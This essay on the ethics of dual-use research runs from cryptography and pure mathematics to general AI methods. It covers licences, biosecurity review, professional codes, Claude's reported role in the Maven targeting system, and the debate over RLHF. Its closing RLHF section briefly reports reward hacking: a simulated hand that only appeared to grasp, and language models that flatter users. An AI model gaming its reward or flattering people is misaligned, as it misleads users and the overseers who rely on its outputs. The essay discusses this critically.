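In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a similar policy for technology in general, which he called *differential technological development*. The policy, as quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. The order in which technologies arrive matters, since a vaccine, for example, is much more useful before an epidemic than after it.

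Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, take low-emission energy as their model, and suggest favouring three kinds of technology. In cryptography, one could fill in their list like this:

- **Defensive technologies** protect people from somebody else's dangerous tool. For example, a deliberately slow way of checking passwords makes it expensive for a thief to guess them.
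- **Safety technologies** make a tool itself less dangerous. Rogaway has designed encryption methods that still give some protection when a programmer uses them carelessly.
- **Substitutes** do the same job with less risk, as wind turbines do for coal. An encrypted messaging app can replace ordinary email.

Sandbrink and colleagues say differential technology development works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives, and they find that both are "sometimes viable". An earlier version of the abstract, also titled *Differential technology development* (2022), adds that the policy can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely.

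Engineers can limit the harm from quantum computers by speeding up the move to ciphers that resist them. Suppose a quantum computer that can break RSA will exist in 12 years, and organisations will finish replacing RSA in 15. Attackers will then have three years to read new messages protected by RSA. Engineers can close that gap by finishing the replacement three years earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they sped up their own change of ciphers because of the weaknesses they found in 2026.

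The advice is less clear for a faster way of finding points in the lattices behind many of the new ciphers. Attackers could use it to break a cipher, and designers could use it to work out how long a key should be. Still, as with the attack on HAWK, it is better for someone to find the method before everyone has adopted the cipher, so the policy can help researchers decide when to look.

The idea of steering a tool towards good uses gives almost no guidance for a theorem in functional analysis. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that if a rule brings any two points closer together by at least some fixed proportion, then applying it repeatedly leads towards the same point from any start. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1" leads towards 2, whether it starts from 0 and gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, or starts from 10 and gives 6, 4, 3 and so on. The theorem explains why one simple method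 of calculating orbits works, and that method applies equally to a weather satellite and to a ballistic missile after its engines stop.

The difficulty is easy to see in symbols. If an attack will be ready in A years and the defence against it in D years, with D larger than A, people are exposed for D − A years. A general result that brings both forward by t years leaves them exposed for

(D − t) − (A − t) = D − A

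which is exactly as long as before. Bostrom made the same point when he called developments that help attack and defence equally "neutral from a security perspective", apart from those made by countries one trusts. Few theorems help both sides by exactly the same amount, but their authors usually can't tell which side will gain more. In a note on their paper, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and colleagues see some merit in extending the policy to methods and techniques. The more general the method, the less they could expect to get from this.

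People also disagree about what counts as defensive. Nielsen gives the example of Reagan's missile shield, which might have made an American first strike more tempting by weakening Soviet retaliation. He also notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously, because it could help governments enforce rules against dangerous inventions. Rogaway wants to make surveillance more expensive. Bostrom and Rogaway both hope to protect the public, but a researcher who tried to follow both would make no progress. Nielsen suggests that independent people with different outlooks should keep reassessing whether a line of work reduces risk.

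### What a licence can forbid

A researcher who can't predict the uses of her work might try to forbid the bad ones. Rogaway did this with his patents on OCB, a fast method that encrypts a message and detects tampering at the same time. In 2013 he offered one free licence for open-source software and another for other non-military software. Most engineers used GCM, an unpatented rival method, and Rogaway gave up his patents in 2021. The armed forces could use GCM too, so his restriction probably denied them very little.

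Programmers have tried similar restrictions on code. In September 2019 Seth Vargo learned that Chef, a company that sold software for managing servers, had a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. He took down some code he had written that Chef's customers relied on. Chef restored a copy within hours, as his licence allowed, but later said it would not renew the contract. That month another programmer, Coraline Ada Ehmke, released the Hippocratic License, which lets people use software freely unless they use it to violate human rights.

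Such a licence is enforced through copyright, because nobody may copy a program without permission and the author can attach conditions to that permission. An American appeals court upheld this for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). But in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about bots in an online game, another court held that breaking a rule about how to use a program infringes copyright only if the rule concerns something copyright covers, such as copying. Otherwise the author may have to sue for breach of contract, and a volunteer who gave the program away would struggle to show what she had lost.

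*Responsible AI licences* forbid listed uses of a trained model and require anyone who adapts the model to pass the restrictions on. Daniel McDuff and colleagues found that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023. The licences are popular with developers, but there is much less evidence that anyone enforces them, and there is no well-known case of a court stopping a harmful use because of one. Meta's licence for its Llama models also banned military use. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Meta said they had no permission, but it could do little about it, and within days it opened the models to American defence agencies.

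Licences work better when the owner has a patent and only a few identifiable customers. In 2016 the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed its gene-editing patents to the seed company Monsanto on condition that Monsanto did not use them to make sterile seeds or to spread altered genes through wild populations. A large company with lawyers has good reason to obey such a condition.

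A mathematician who proves a theorem has no such control over the people who use it. Copyright protects the wording of her paper and the code of her program, but not the method they describe, and patent law mostly excludes general mathematics. If a number theorist speeds up the number field sieve and releases her program under the Hippocratic License, a security service that wants to read dissidents' messages can take the method from her paper and write its own program without agreeing to her terms. The extra programming might take a few weeks.

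## Can the profession carry the duty instead of the individual?

A number theorist can do very little about a security service that rewrites her program, and it may not be her job to try. When a chemist discovers a drug, regulators decide whether companies may sell it and doctors decide who should take it, while the chemist returns to research. Some people think mathematics could have a similar *division of moral labour*, in which institutions oversee how individual mathematicians' research is used.

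*Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on the misuse of language technology, describes a simple version of this view. Machine learning has so many uses that stopping every line of research that might lead to harm isn't feasible, so governments should forbid the misuse instead. This approach suits general results because nobody has to predict how people will use a theorem. But as Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) points out, governments often regulate a technology only after it has begun to circulate.

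### Biology's committees

An institution could take the duty off individuals only if it heard about dangerous results before they spread, understood them, and could delay them or repair whatever they threatened. Biologists have built some of this. After the attacks of September 2001, some American commentators complained that published papers gave terrorists a blueprint for biological weapons. A UK Parliament briefing lists what followed, including a joint statement by journal editors and the creation of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004.

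In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details of two studies in which researchers had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Three months later, after reading revised versions, it recommended publishing both in full, and the journals did. By then the dangerous work was long finished. A 2014 policy required American universities to review research earlier. It covered federally funded projects that involved any of 15 listed germs and toxins and might have any of seven listed effects, such as making a vaccine less effective.

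A committee can check a project against a list without much foresight. Nobody could write such a list for theorems in general, but cryptographers could write one for their own field by naming the hardness assumptions that ciphers now in use depend on. Checking against that list would catch a much faster way of factoring, but it would have missed Kani's 1997 paper on curves, which was used in 2022 to break SIDH, a proposed key-exchange method.

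Bioethicists disagree about who should do the reviewing. According to *The dual use of research ethics committees*, David Resnik thinks that ordinary ethics committees should stick to protecting the people who take part in experiments, and that separate committees should deal with dual use. Frida Kuhlau, a bioethicist at Uppsala, proposed instead that ethics boards become places where researchers and security experts talk. She thought individual researchers seldom have all the skills to judge the risks alone, according to the university's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics.

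Yet even where there are rules, the judgement tends to fall to the researcher. At the Technical University of Denmark, the head of department is responsible for the process, but the Danish authorities suggest that researchers make the assessment because they know the subject best. This problem would be worse in pure mathematics, where perhaps a dozen people can follow a new proof and none of them knows much about misuses such as ransomware.

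### The Cambridge levels

Chiodo reaches a similar conclusion about companies, after hearing mathematicians say that ethics is a matter for management. A manager with a history degree might recognise a social harm but couldn't find it in the mathematics. A manager with a mathematics degree has usually had no more ethical training than the staff. A manager with both kinds of training, Chiodo's "magic manager", still wouldn't have time to check everyone's work. He therefore argues that mathematicians must at least take the first step themselves. This is a good argument that mathematicians have to notice problems, but it doesn't show that they also have to solve them.

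In 2018 Chiodo and Piers Bursill-Hall, a historian of mathematics, sorted mathematicians into levels by how they engage with ethics. The levels measure how far an activity takes people from their own mathematics, not how virtuous they are. The last column of the table applies the levels to a number theorist.

| Level | Belief or activity | What it could mean for her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Believing there is no ethics in mathematics | Carrying on as before |
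| 1 | Realising that mathematical work raises ethical issues | Asking who pays for her research, and why |
| 2 | Speaking out to other mathematicians | Mentioning ransomware when she teaches RSA |
| 3 | Taking a seat at the tables of power | Advising a parliament on encryption law |
| 4 | Calling out other people's bad mathematics | Showing in public that a company's cipher is weak |

Levels 3 and 4 have little to do with her own theorems. At these levels she applies her training to problems other people have made, and some of this work needs skills she may lack. *Mathematicians and Ethical Engagement* (2022) notes that engineers learn as undergraduates to deal with politicians and managers, while mathematicians seldom do.

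Chiodo's best example of level 4 is the case of Sally Clark, an English solicitor convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had told the court that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. The figure came from squaring 1 in 8,543, which is correct only if a first death makes a second no more likely. The Royal Statistical Society objected publicly in 2001, and the Court of Appeal freed Clark in 2003. The court did so mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed some test results, so the society does not deserve all the credit, but a lone statistician would have found it harder to draw attention to the error.

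Chiodo says few mathematicians do this kind of work, partly because it brings them no papers or promotions. Departments could change that by counting it toward promotion.

### "Someone else might"

When employers say "If you don't do it, someone else will", Chiodo tells students to change "will" to "might", for two reasons. First, mathematicians are scarce and their half-finished work is hard to hand over, so a refusal may cause a delay, which may be enough if the chance to use a weapon or a software flaw soon passes. Second, the employer's sentence is logically equivalent to "If no one else does it, you will", which sounds absurd if the job is to build a nuclear bomb.

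The logical point shows that the employer has assumed somebody will do the job, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false. If twelve qualified people have applied, it is probably true. Scarcity is a better reason, but it may not last, because AI systems now do research mathematics and an employer who can't find a willing mathematician may be able to manage without one.

Chiodo's most useful advice is to reach an agreement with colleagues before trouble starts. Suppose each member of a team of five has a 20 per cent chance of objecting to a request. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03 per cent. If they have agreed that one objection stops the work for everybody, the chance that the team refuses is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67 per cent. The agreement would also block some harmless work. The employer could hire another team,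 but five people are harder to replace than one.

Such an agreement has to cover methods as well as projects. Chiodo imagines a mathematician who refuses to build tools for reading journalists' email but agrees to build them for investigating tax evaders. Her employer can then use the tools on the journalists without telling her. Choosing her project gives her less control over how her work is used when the method is more general.

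Chiodo also thinks that coordinated disclosure (he calls it responsible disclosure) applies to number theory that could break important ciphers and to very powerful AI tools, but he doesn't set out a procedure. An author with a dangerous theorem may not know whom to contact. A professional body could easily fix this by keeping a list of cryptographers who had agreed to read such results in confidence. Having the list ready would also help prevent rumours like those about the lattice results.

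### Who is the mathematician's patient?

People often call for a mathematicians' version of the Hippocratic oath after something has gone wrong. Two financial modellers wrote one after the 2008 crash, and the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry asked for one in 2019. *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (Müller, Chiodo and Franklin, 2021) goes through a modern medical oath clause by clause to see which parts would apply to mathematicians.

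Their main difficulty was deciding who the patient would be. A doctor usually meets the patient and has agreed to act in that person's interest. Someone who improves a search engine affects its users, its advertisers, the people who see the advertisements and the employer, and what helps one of these may hurt another. The people affected by a pure mathematician's work may not have been born when it is done.

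There is also nobody to enforce an oath, because mathematics has no equivalent of the medical regulator, which can stop a doctor from practising. A voluntary oath for operations researchers, proposed in 2002, had 75 signatures by 2009. Chiodo adds that the medical oath is a short reminder of a large system of training, rules and discipline that doctors already have. Mathematicians would be swearing an oath in the hope of getting such a system.

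Müller and his co-authors find a more promising idea in the law of negligence. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue under. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty of care, because people must avoid foreseeable injury to their "neighbours", meaning anyone their acts affect so closely that they ought to have that person in mind. On this test, a cipher's users are neighbours of anyone about to publish an attack on it, but Kani had no such neighbours in 1997.

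The proposal starts with small steps, such as adding ethics to the mission statements of departments and companies. It also includes ethics courses in every mathematics degree, an international code, and complaints procedures under which societies would publish their findings. James Franklin, who taught one of these courses in Sydney for years, got the job after his embarrassed head of department told him they would be desperate to find someone if he said no.

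### The case for level 0

Some mathematicians doubt that pure research needs any of this. In *Mathematics and Ethics*, Hersh (1990) argued that the ethical component of pure research is "not zero", but too small to take very seriously. He therefore concluded, in a passage Pearson quotes in *The Critical Study of Ethics in Mathematics*, that pure mathematicians should take extra care over their duties as citizens, teachers and colleagues.

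Hersh seems right about most pure mathematics where blame is concerned. Buell and Piercey (2019), in *Ethics in Mathematics*, report that Whitfield Diffie asked a Cambridge conference how far pure mathematicians are responsible for applications that nobody thinks of for 150 years. If foreseeability matters, they are hardly responsible at all. But Hersh was describing the whole subject, and responsibility that is small on average need not be small for the few people who work on factoring.

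In *Ethics of Mathematics*, Franklin (1991) replied that Hersh had missed the big issue, which is what else such clever people could have done with their time. He argued that mathematicians can't justify spending their lives on theorems unless theorems have value comparable to that of medical discoveries. If theorems do have such value in themselves, he said, mathematicians should say so and stop selling the subject as useful. The challenge is serious, but it applies equally to theorems that nobody will ever misuse.

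Roman Kossak, a logician, wrote *Is there Ethics in Mathematics?* in answer to the Cambridge project, and puts himself at level 0 because he thinks general ethics is enough. Chiodo and Bursill-Hall portray the typical mathematician as someone who avoids public argument and is no good on committees, a portrait Kossak calls "cartoonish and false". As a student in Warsaw in the 1970s, he knew mathematicians who were working against the communist government. One of his teachers, Janusz Onyszkiewicz, became spokesman for the Solidarity trade union and later served twice as defence minister. Another, Andrzej Zarach, gave a course on proof theory so difficult that everyone dropped out except a known police informant, whom Zarach taught until the end of the semester.

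Kossak thinks people learn to behave well from role models like these, and doubts that anyone learns it from a course. His stories are good evidence against the portrait but weaker evidence about the uses of mathematics, because Onyszkiewicz and Zarach were risking their careers over politics, not over what someone might do with a theorem. If role models matter as much as Kossak believes, the profession still has a job to do in choosing whom to honour.

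### What the codes cover

The professional societies disagree about how far a member's duties extend beyond clients and colleagues. Under the 2014 version of the Royal Statistical Society's code, members must put the public good above their duties to employers, clients and the profession, and must avoid harming basic human rights. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines, like the operations researchers' guidelines of 1971, are mostly about honest work. The 2019 revision, which Müller and colleagues cite, deals mainly with matters such as plagiarism and fair hiring.

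Pearson thinks the American guidelines rest on an assumption that doing mathematics is good, or at least neutral. That is a little unfair, because they also make mathematicians responsible for telling their employers, and if necessary the public, when their work may affect public health or safety. But this duty covers only dangers a mathematician has already noticed. The Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code goes further and requires people who cause unintended harm to undo or reduce it as far as they can. A mathematician whose theorem breaks a cipher can't undo the theorem, but she could help engineers replace the cipher.

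Guidance for biologists and mathematicians differs more sharply on secrecy. Under a 2005 code reprinted in *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010), biologists should restrict information to those who need it if others could readily use it for bioterrorism. Under the American mathematicians' guidelines, security must sometimes come first, but members should resist excessive demands for secrecy. The difference is reasonable if, as Goldwasser argues, people come to trust ciphers through public attempts to break them.

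### The Leiden Declaration

The most prominent recent statement is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which came out of a conference on mechanised mathematics at Leiden University in September 2025. About 60 people from ten countries attended, including mathematicians, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A smaller group then spent eight months writing the declaration, with comments from other mathematicians. It was published on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

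Most of the declaration is about AI's effects on mathematics, such as muddled credit for results and overloaded reviewers. The last of its eleven recommendations to individuals is broader. Under it, mathematicians should evaluate the ethical consequences of their research as well as they can, "and if necessary withdraw from harmful work". This is a mild form of the withdrawal position, since each mathematician decides which work is harmful.

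The working group also warned that "by failing to act, we run the risk of becoming complicit" in supporting dangerous technologies. That uses "complicit" loosely, because someone who does nothing may not have knowingly contributed to anything. The warning applies better to a mathematician who keeps writing computer-checkable proofs after learning that companies train AI systems on them.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* makes eight recommendations to mathematical organisations, including setting rules for publishing, supporting public laboratories, and finding lawyers for members who work with companies. None of the eight directly calls for looking into harmful uses. The declaration asks governments to regulate the AI industry. The individual mathematician must therefore still judge what a piece of research might do, and is often badly placed to do so. The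 lawyers might at least help a mathematician who wants to object.

### Which duties are reasonable?

In *Taking due care* (2008), Kuhlau and her colleagues proposed five criteria for deciding which duties a scientist should accept. The criteria roughly require that preventing the harm is part of the scientist's role and within her power, that the harm is foreseeable and outweighs the benefits, and that nobody else could prevent it more easily. They concluded that biologists are not responsible for stopping bioterrorism, but that it is reasonable to expect them to think about how others could misuse their work, guard dangerous material and report suspicious activity.

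The table applies the criteria to Kani's theorem and to a program that forecasts burglaries for a police force.

| Criterion | Kani's theorem, 1997 | Burglary forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the author's role? | No, he was counting curves | Yes, the police are paying for a program that works |
| Within the author's power? | No, there was nothing to protect yet | Partly, she can test for feedback before delivery |
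| Foreseeable? | No | Yes, patrols affect which crimes the police record |
| Harm greater than the benefit? | Nobody could have said | Disputed, but people can measure both |
| Could others prevent it more easily? | Yes, the cipher's designers | Not easily, unless they have the program and the data |

Kani had no duty to prevent the break of SIKE, while the forecaster clearly has a duty to test the forecasts. Someone who found a fast factoring method today would be much closer to the forecaster's position, because she could foresee the harm and delay publishing, though she might reasonably say that protecting the internet was not part of her role.

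Professional bodies can change the answer to the last question in the table. If a competent group were ready to receive dangerous results, a mathematician could fulfill most of her duty by sending it hers and answering its questions. Without such a group, she has to do more of the work herself.

### Do codes and courses change what people do?

Kossak's doubts about ethics courses can be partly tested, and the results are mixed. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers eleven short stories about ethical problems at work. Telling some of them to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics did not observably change their decisions. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change behaviour by publishing a code, although the participants had no job at stake and no colleagues to talk to.

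Teaching did better in a 2020 study by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. They had university students discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then checked what the students bought on campus. The share of meals with meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed eating meat, and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had discussed charity.

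So a class can change what people do, at least for a while and when the change is as easy as ordering a different dish. Refusing a project or leaving a job is much harder. Neither study followed mathematicians into their careers. Someone could now compare the jobs that Chiodo's students took with those of their classmates, but his course is optional, and the students who chose it probably already cared more about ethics.

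## What follows for people who build general AI methods?

Some of Chiodo's students have probably gone to work on AI, where others may use their results within months. A *general AI method* is a training technique, architecture or theory that improves AI systems whatever people use them for. The best-known example is the transformer, a neural network design that a team mostly from Google published in 2017 and tested mainly on translating English into German and French. Engineers now use transformers in chatbots, in programs that predict the shapes of proteins, and in systems that help armies choose targets.

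### How a method differs from a theorem

The transformer resembles a theorem in that nobody in 2017 could have listed its uses, and anyone can copy it from the paper that introduced it. A good programmer can write a small one in a few hundred lines of code. Google holds an American patent on the design, but its rivals build transformers anyway.

However, building the most capable systems takes enormous amounts of data and many thousands of expensive chips as well as an understanding of the method, while someone who reads a proof may need only a pencil to use it. Governments can restrict the sale of those chips, much as they guard fissile material.

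AI methods also come into use much faster. In May 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization, a simpler way of training a language model on people's preferences. By October the company Hugging Face had released a chatbot trained with it. More than two centuries passed between Euler's theorem and its use in RSA. An author who needs to look only five months ahead is much more likely to foresee who will use her work.

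There are also usually fewer people between the author and the user. Someone who invents a training technique at an AI company may work near the people who put it into a product, just as Cooley and Garwin worked for the same company, so she can ask them what it is for.

A company that offers a model as a service keeps some control over it, unlike Euler and Wiener, who had none over their mathematics. Customers send requests to the company's computers, so the company can refuse some of them, look for misuse, change the model or close an account. Meta gave up most of this control when it let people download its Llama models.

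### Claude in the Maven system

Even so, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, does not know what his company's model Claude did in one of the worst incidents of the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission blamed an American airstrike and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some other counts are higher.

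American forces were choosing targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, a program that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials confirmed this. Claude was part of Maven, but accounts of its role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it scanned and summarised documents. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a newspaper report that the military also used it to identify targets and simulate battles.

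Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target list over many years and did not notice that part of a military compound had become a school. In October Bloomberg reported that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then recommended it for attack, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. These accounts are compatible, since people may have made the original mistake and the software may then have passed it on faster than other people checked it.

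| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The United States hit the school | Strong, though the Pentagon had published no findings by late October |
| Its forces used Maven to help choose targets | Senior officials said so |
| Claude was part of Maven | Many reports, and Amodei did not dispute it |
| Maven recommended the school site | Unnamed people involved in the internal review |
| Claude contributed to that recommendation | None in public, for or against |
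| A person properly checked the target | Unknown |

In June Amodei called the strike terrible but said it had not broken Anthropic's policies. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He said he thought a human had made the final decision, as the company's principle requires, but the article points out that he can't know whether anyone followed the principle if he doesn't know how the model was used.

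Amodei's defence treats the person who approved the strike as an intervening agent. But Hart and Honoré's argument covers only people who know what they are doing and intend the harm, which excludes an officer who believed that the school was a barracks. Whoever supplies software for choosing targets can foresee that some of the targets will be wrong, so the officer's approval does not excuse the supplier. The supplier's better defence is that the risk was reasonable, for example because the software would prevent more mistakes than it caused, but nobody has published the evidence needed to judge that.

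Human approval also takes time. The military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If checking a target properly takes an hour, checking them all would fill a twelve-hour shift for more than 80 people. Reviewers had presumably checked many of the targets before the war. Still, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, warned that making more decisions is no use if they aren't the right ones.

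### What control was worth

Anthropic did try to steer how Claude was used. Its policies ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and in February it refused new contract terms that it thought would weaken those limits, as Fortune (2026) reported. Neither limit covers a strike that a person approves. Anthropic had told Fortune that it had not discussed with the Pentagon how Claude was used in specific operations, so it had little chance of noticing a problem.

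The government responded to the refusal by declaring Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, which led to lawsuits. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, hours before the first strikes on Iran. The military used it anyway, because Claude was built so deeply into the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. A supplier can therefore lose the customer's goodwill and still have its product used in a war.

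Leaving earlier might not have changed much either. Google worked on an early version of Maven and withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected, and Palantir took over the work, according to Defense One (2026). The Pentagon had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic. Withdrawing would have kept Anthropic out of Maven, as refusing kept Richardson out of gas research, but Maven would probably still have used language models. A company that stays could at least go beyond listing forbidden uses and require the customer to keep records of what the model did and let an auditor with security clearance read them when something goes wrong.

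### From computer vision to surveillance

Most researchers never sign a contract with an army, so they need evidence about whole fields to learn where their work goes. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023, published in *Nature* in 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues traced research in computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images and video. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They classed a patent as surveillance if it contained at least one word from a list of indicator words.

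Surveillance patents cited 50 per cent of the papers that any patent cited in the 1990s, and 79 per cent in the 2010s. The number of papers they cited rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840, mostly because patents cited more papers overall. The total number of cited papers grew 3.5-fold, while the share cited by surveillance patents grew only about 1.6-fold.

The team also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. In the published version, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people, according to the journal's press release, reprinted in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* Some papers obscured this by calling people "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentioned humans in its text, but tiny print in its first figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the objects.

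These figures are good evidence that surveillance is a normal use of the field's work. They are weaker evidence of harm, because the definitions are broad. A car that detects pedestrians in order to stop for them extracts data about human bodies, and a patent could mention surveillance only in passing. A study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower definition, limited to algorithms that could be used to watch individuals or groups, such as facial recognition. It notes that people often use even these for harmless purposes, such as tagging friends in photographs. The percentages also leave out papers that no patent cited.

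But the study does weaken the excuse that surveillance never occurred to the researchers, because Kalluri and colleagues took the uses from what researchers and inventors had written themselves. An author whose paper offers a better way to follow people through a crowd can't use that excuse, though an author with a better way to find edges in a picture still might. Abeba Birhane, who co-wrote the study, suggests in a statement from Trinity College Dublin that researchers could refuse such projects, protest together or study the field's ethics.

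### What researchers say about their own work

In 2020 only, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its expected broader impact, good and bad. Researchers doing very theoretical work could write that this did not apply to them.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements, which averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of authors opted out, but the rate was 25 per cent for theory and 24 per cent for optimization, compared with 2 per cent for applications. Three-quarters of the theorists therefore wrote something, even though the organisers had told them they needn't. The longest statement, at more than 4,300 words, came with GPT-3, a very general language model, so an author can have something to say even about very general work.

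Theorists wrote very different things. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements. In 9 per cent, authors indicated that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 10 per cent, authors called their work theoretical but still described possible or indirect consequences, such as helping others design better security tools. One team working on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success, wrote that any such method, including theirs, "runs the risk of being applied to military activities".

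That last statement is true, but like the calculation that one of 200 users will probably misuse a result, it would apply to thousands of papers, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The security example is more useful because it specifies a kind of user and what they might do.

The conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. NeurIPS (2026) now requires authors to complete the checklist, which includes a question about societal impacts, and to consider possible harms, which they can discuss anywhere in the paper. Some answers are very short. *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) answers that the question does not apply, because the method is foundational and has no clear path to harm or benefit. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) mentions a benefit, that the method makes it harder for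 researchers to fish for a significant result, and acknowledges that it does not address any harms. Both answers are probably reasonable for statistical tools.

The conference also refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. This rule would exclude a paper on warheads but hardly any papers on general methods, because their primary goal is almost always something else. In 2020 the organisers sent only 13 papers to their ethics advisers and rejected four, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021).

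Most AI products combine software from many people, which makes it easy for each of them to think that the ethics is somebody else's job. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a 2023 paper on what they called dislocated accountability. The engineers often thought that the questions in ethics guidelines were outside their power, skills or responsibility. Someone who wrote a general component would say that the risks depended on the product, and someone who built the product would say that the component came from elsewhere.

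Modular design has advantages, because nobody could build a large program if every programmer had to understand all of it. But the engineers' reasoning is wrong if everyone in the chain uses it. The programmer who writes a face-detection component knows how often it fails on dark skin or in poor light, and the person who sells the finished camera knows who is buying it. The programmer can pass on what she knows without predicting every product that will use the component.

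### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most disputed example of a general AI method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which companies use to turn a language model into a helpful assistant. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. People repeat this for thousands of requests.
2. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
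3. They adjust the original model so that it writes answers with higher scores, but penalise it for straying too far from how it wrote before.

In the usual version, the reward model's scores r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> give the probability that a person will prefer answer A:

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A scores two points more than B, it is about 88 per cent.

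Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They taught a simulated figure to do a backflip without writing a formula for a good one, using about 900 human judgements that took a person less than an hour. Christiano worked on the method for safety reasons, because he wanted AI systems to pursue what people want instead of a crude measure of it.

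The method also made AI much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That November it released ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, and other companies rushed to catch up.

Critics who think advanced AI is dangerous and society needs time to prepare accused Christiano and others of speeding up its development. He answered them in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF had done little for companies' profits so far, because simpler techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. He also argued that if researchers had held it back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced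 a more sudden change when they found out what it could do.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was not persuaded. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Microsoft and Google, and guessed that its effect was like adding $10 billion of investment in more capable AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mostly because it was easy for anyone to talk to, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. It is hard to say who was right, because OpenAI never released the same chatbot without RLHF for comparison.

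Christiano and his colleagues could foresee far more than Euler could. They worked for two of the world's leading AI companies, and they could foresee that a system that did what people wanted would be more useful and so would attract more money. They probably couldn't have foreseen how the public would take to ChatGPT, which surprised even OpenAI. That alone doesn't excuse them, but they had a serious reason for taking the risk.

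Christiano is somewhat less responsible for the effects of chatbots if others would have developed them without him. Other researchers had trained programs from human judgements before 2017, so somebody would probably have applied the idea to language models within a few years. If he and his colleagues brought chatbots forward by one year, they added only one year of harms and benefits. But that year may matter more than most if safety researchers needed it to prepare, just as engineers may need an extra year to replace a cipher. Christiano's argument about sudden change supports the opposite view, that earlier chatbots help people prepare, because people may prepare only when they can see what AI does, but this argument works only if they use the warning.

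The method is weakest at steering. A reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good for them. In one early experiment, people were supposed to reward a simulated robot hand for grasping an object, but it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Language models trained on human approval similarly tend to flatter their users. The method can also optimize for anyone's approval, so a government could use it to train a model that spreads propaganda politely.

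Christiano granted in the same essay that progress in RLHF is not automatically progress in making AI safe. This matters because an author who says her research makes a tool safer should be able to name the danger it reduces. RLHF did reduce some dangers, such as models ignoring instructions or readily insulting people. Given what Christiano and his colleagues knew in 2017, it seems reasonable that they went ahead, but they had less excuse than most authors for not thinking about the commercial effects.

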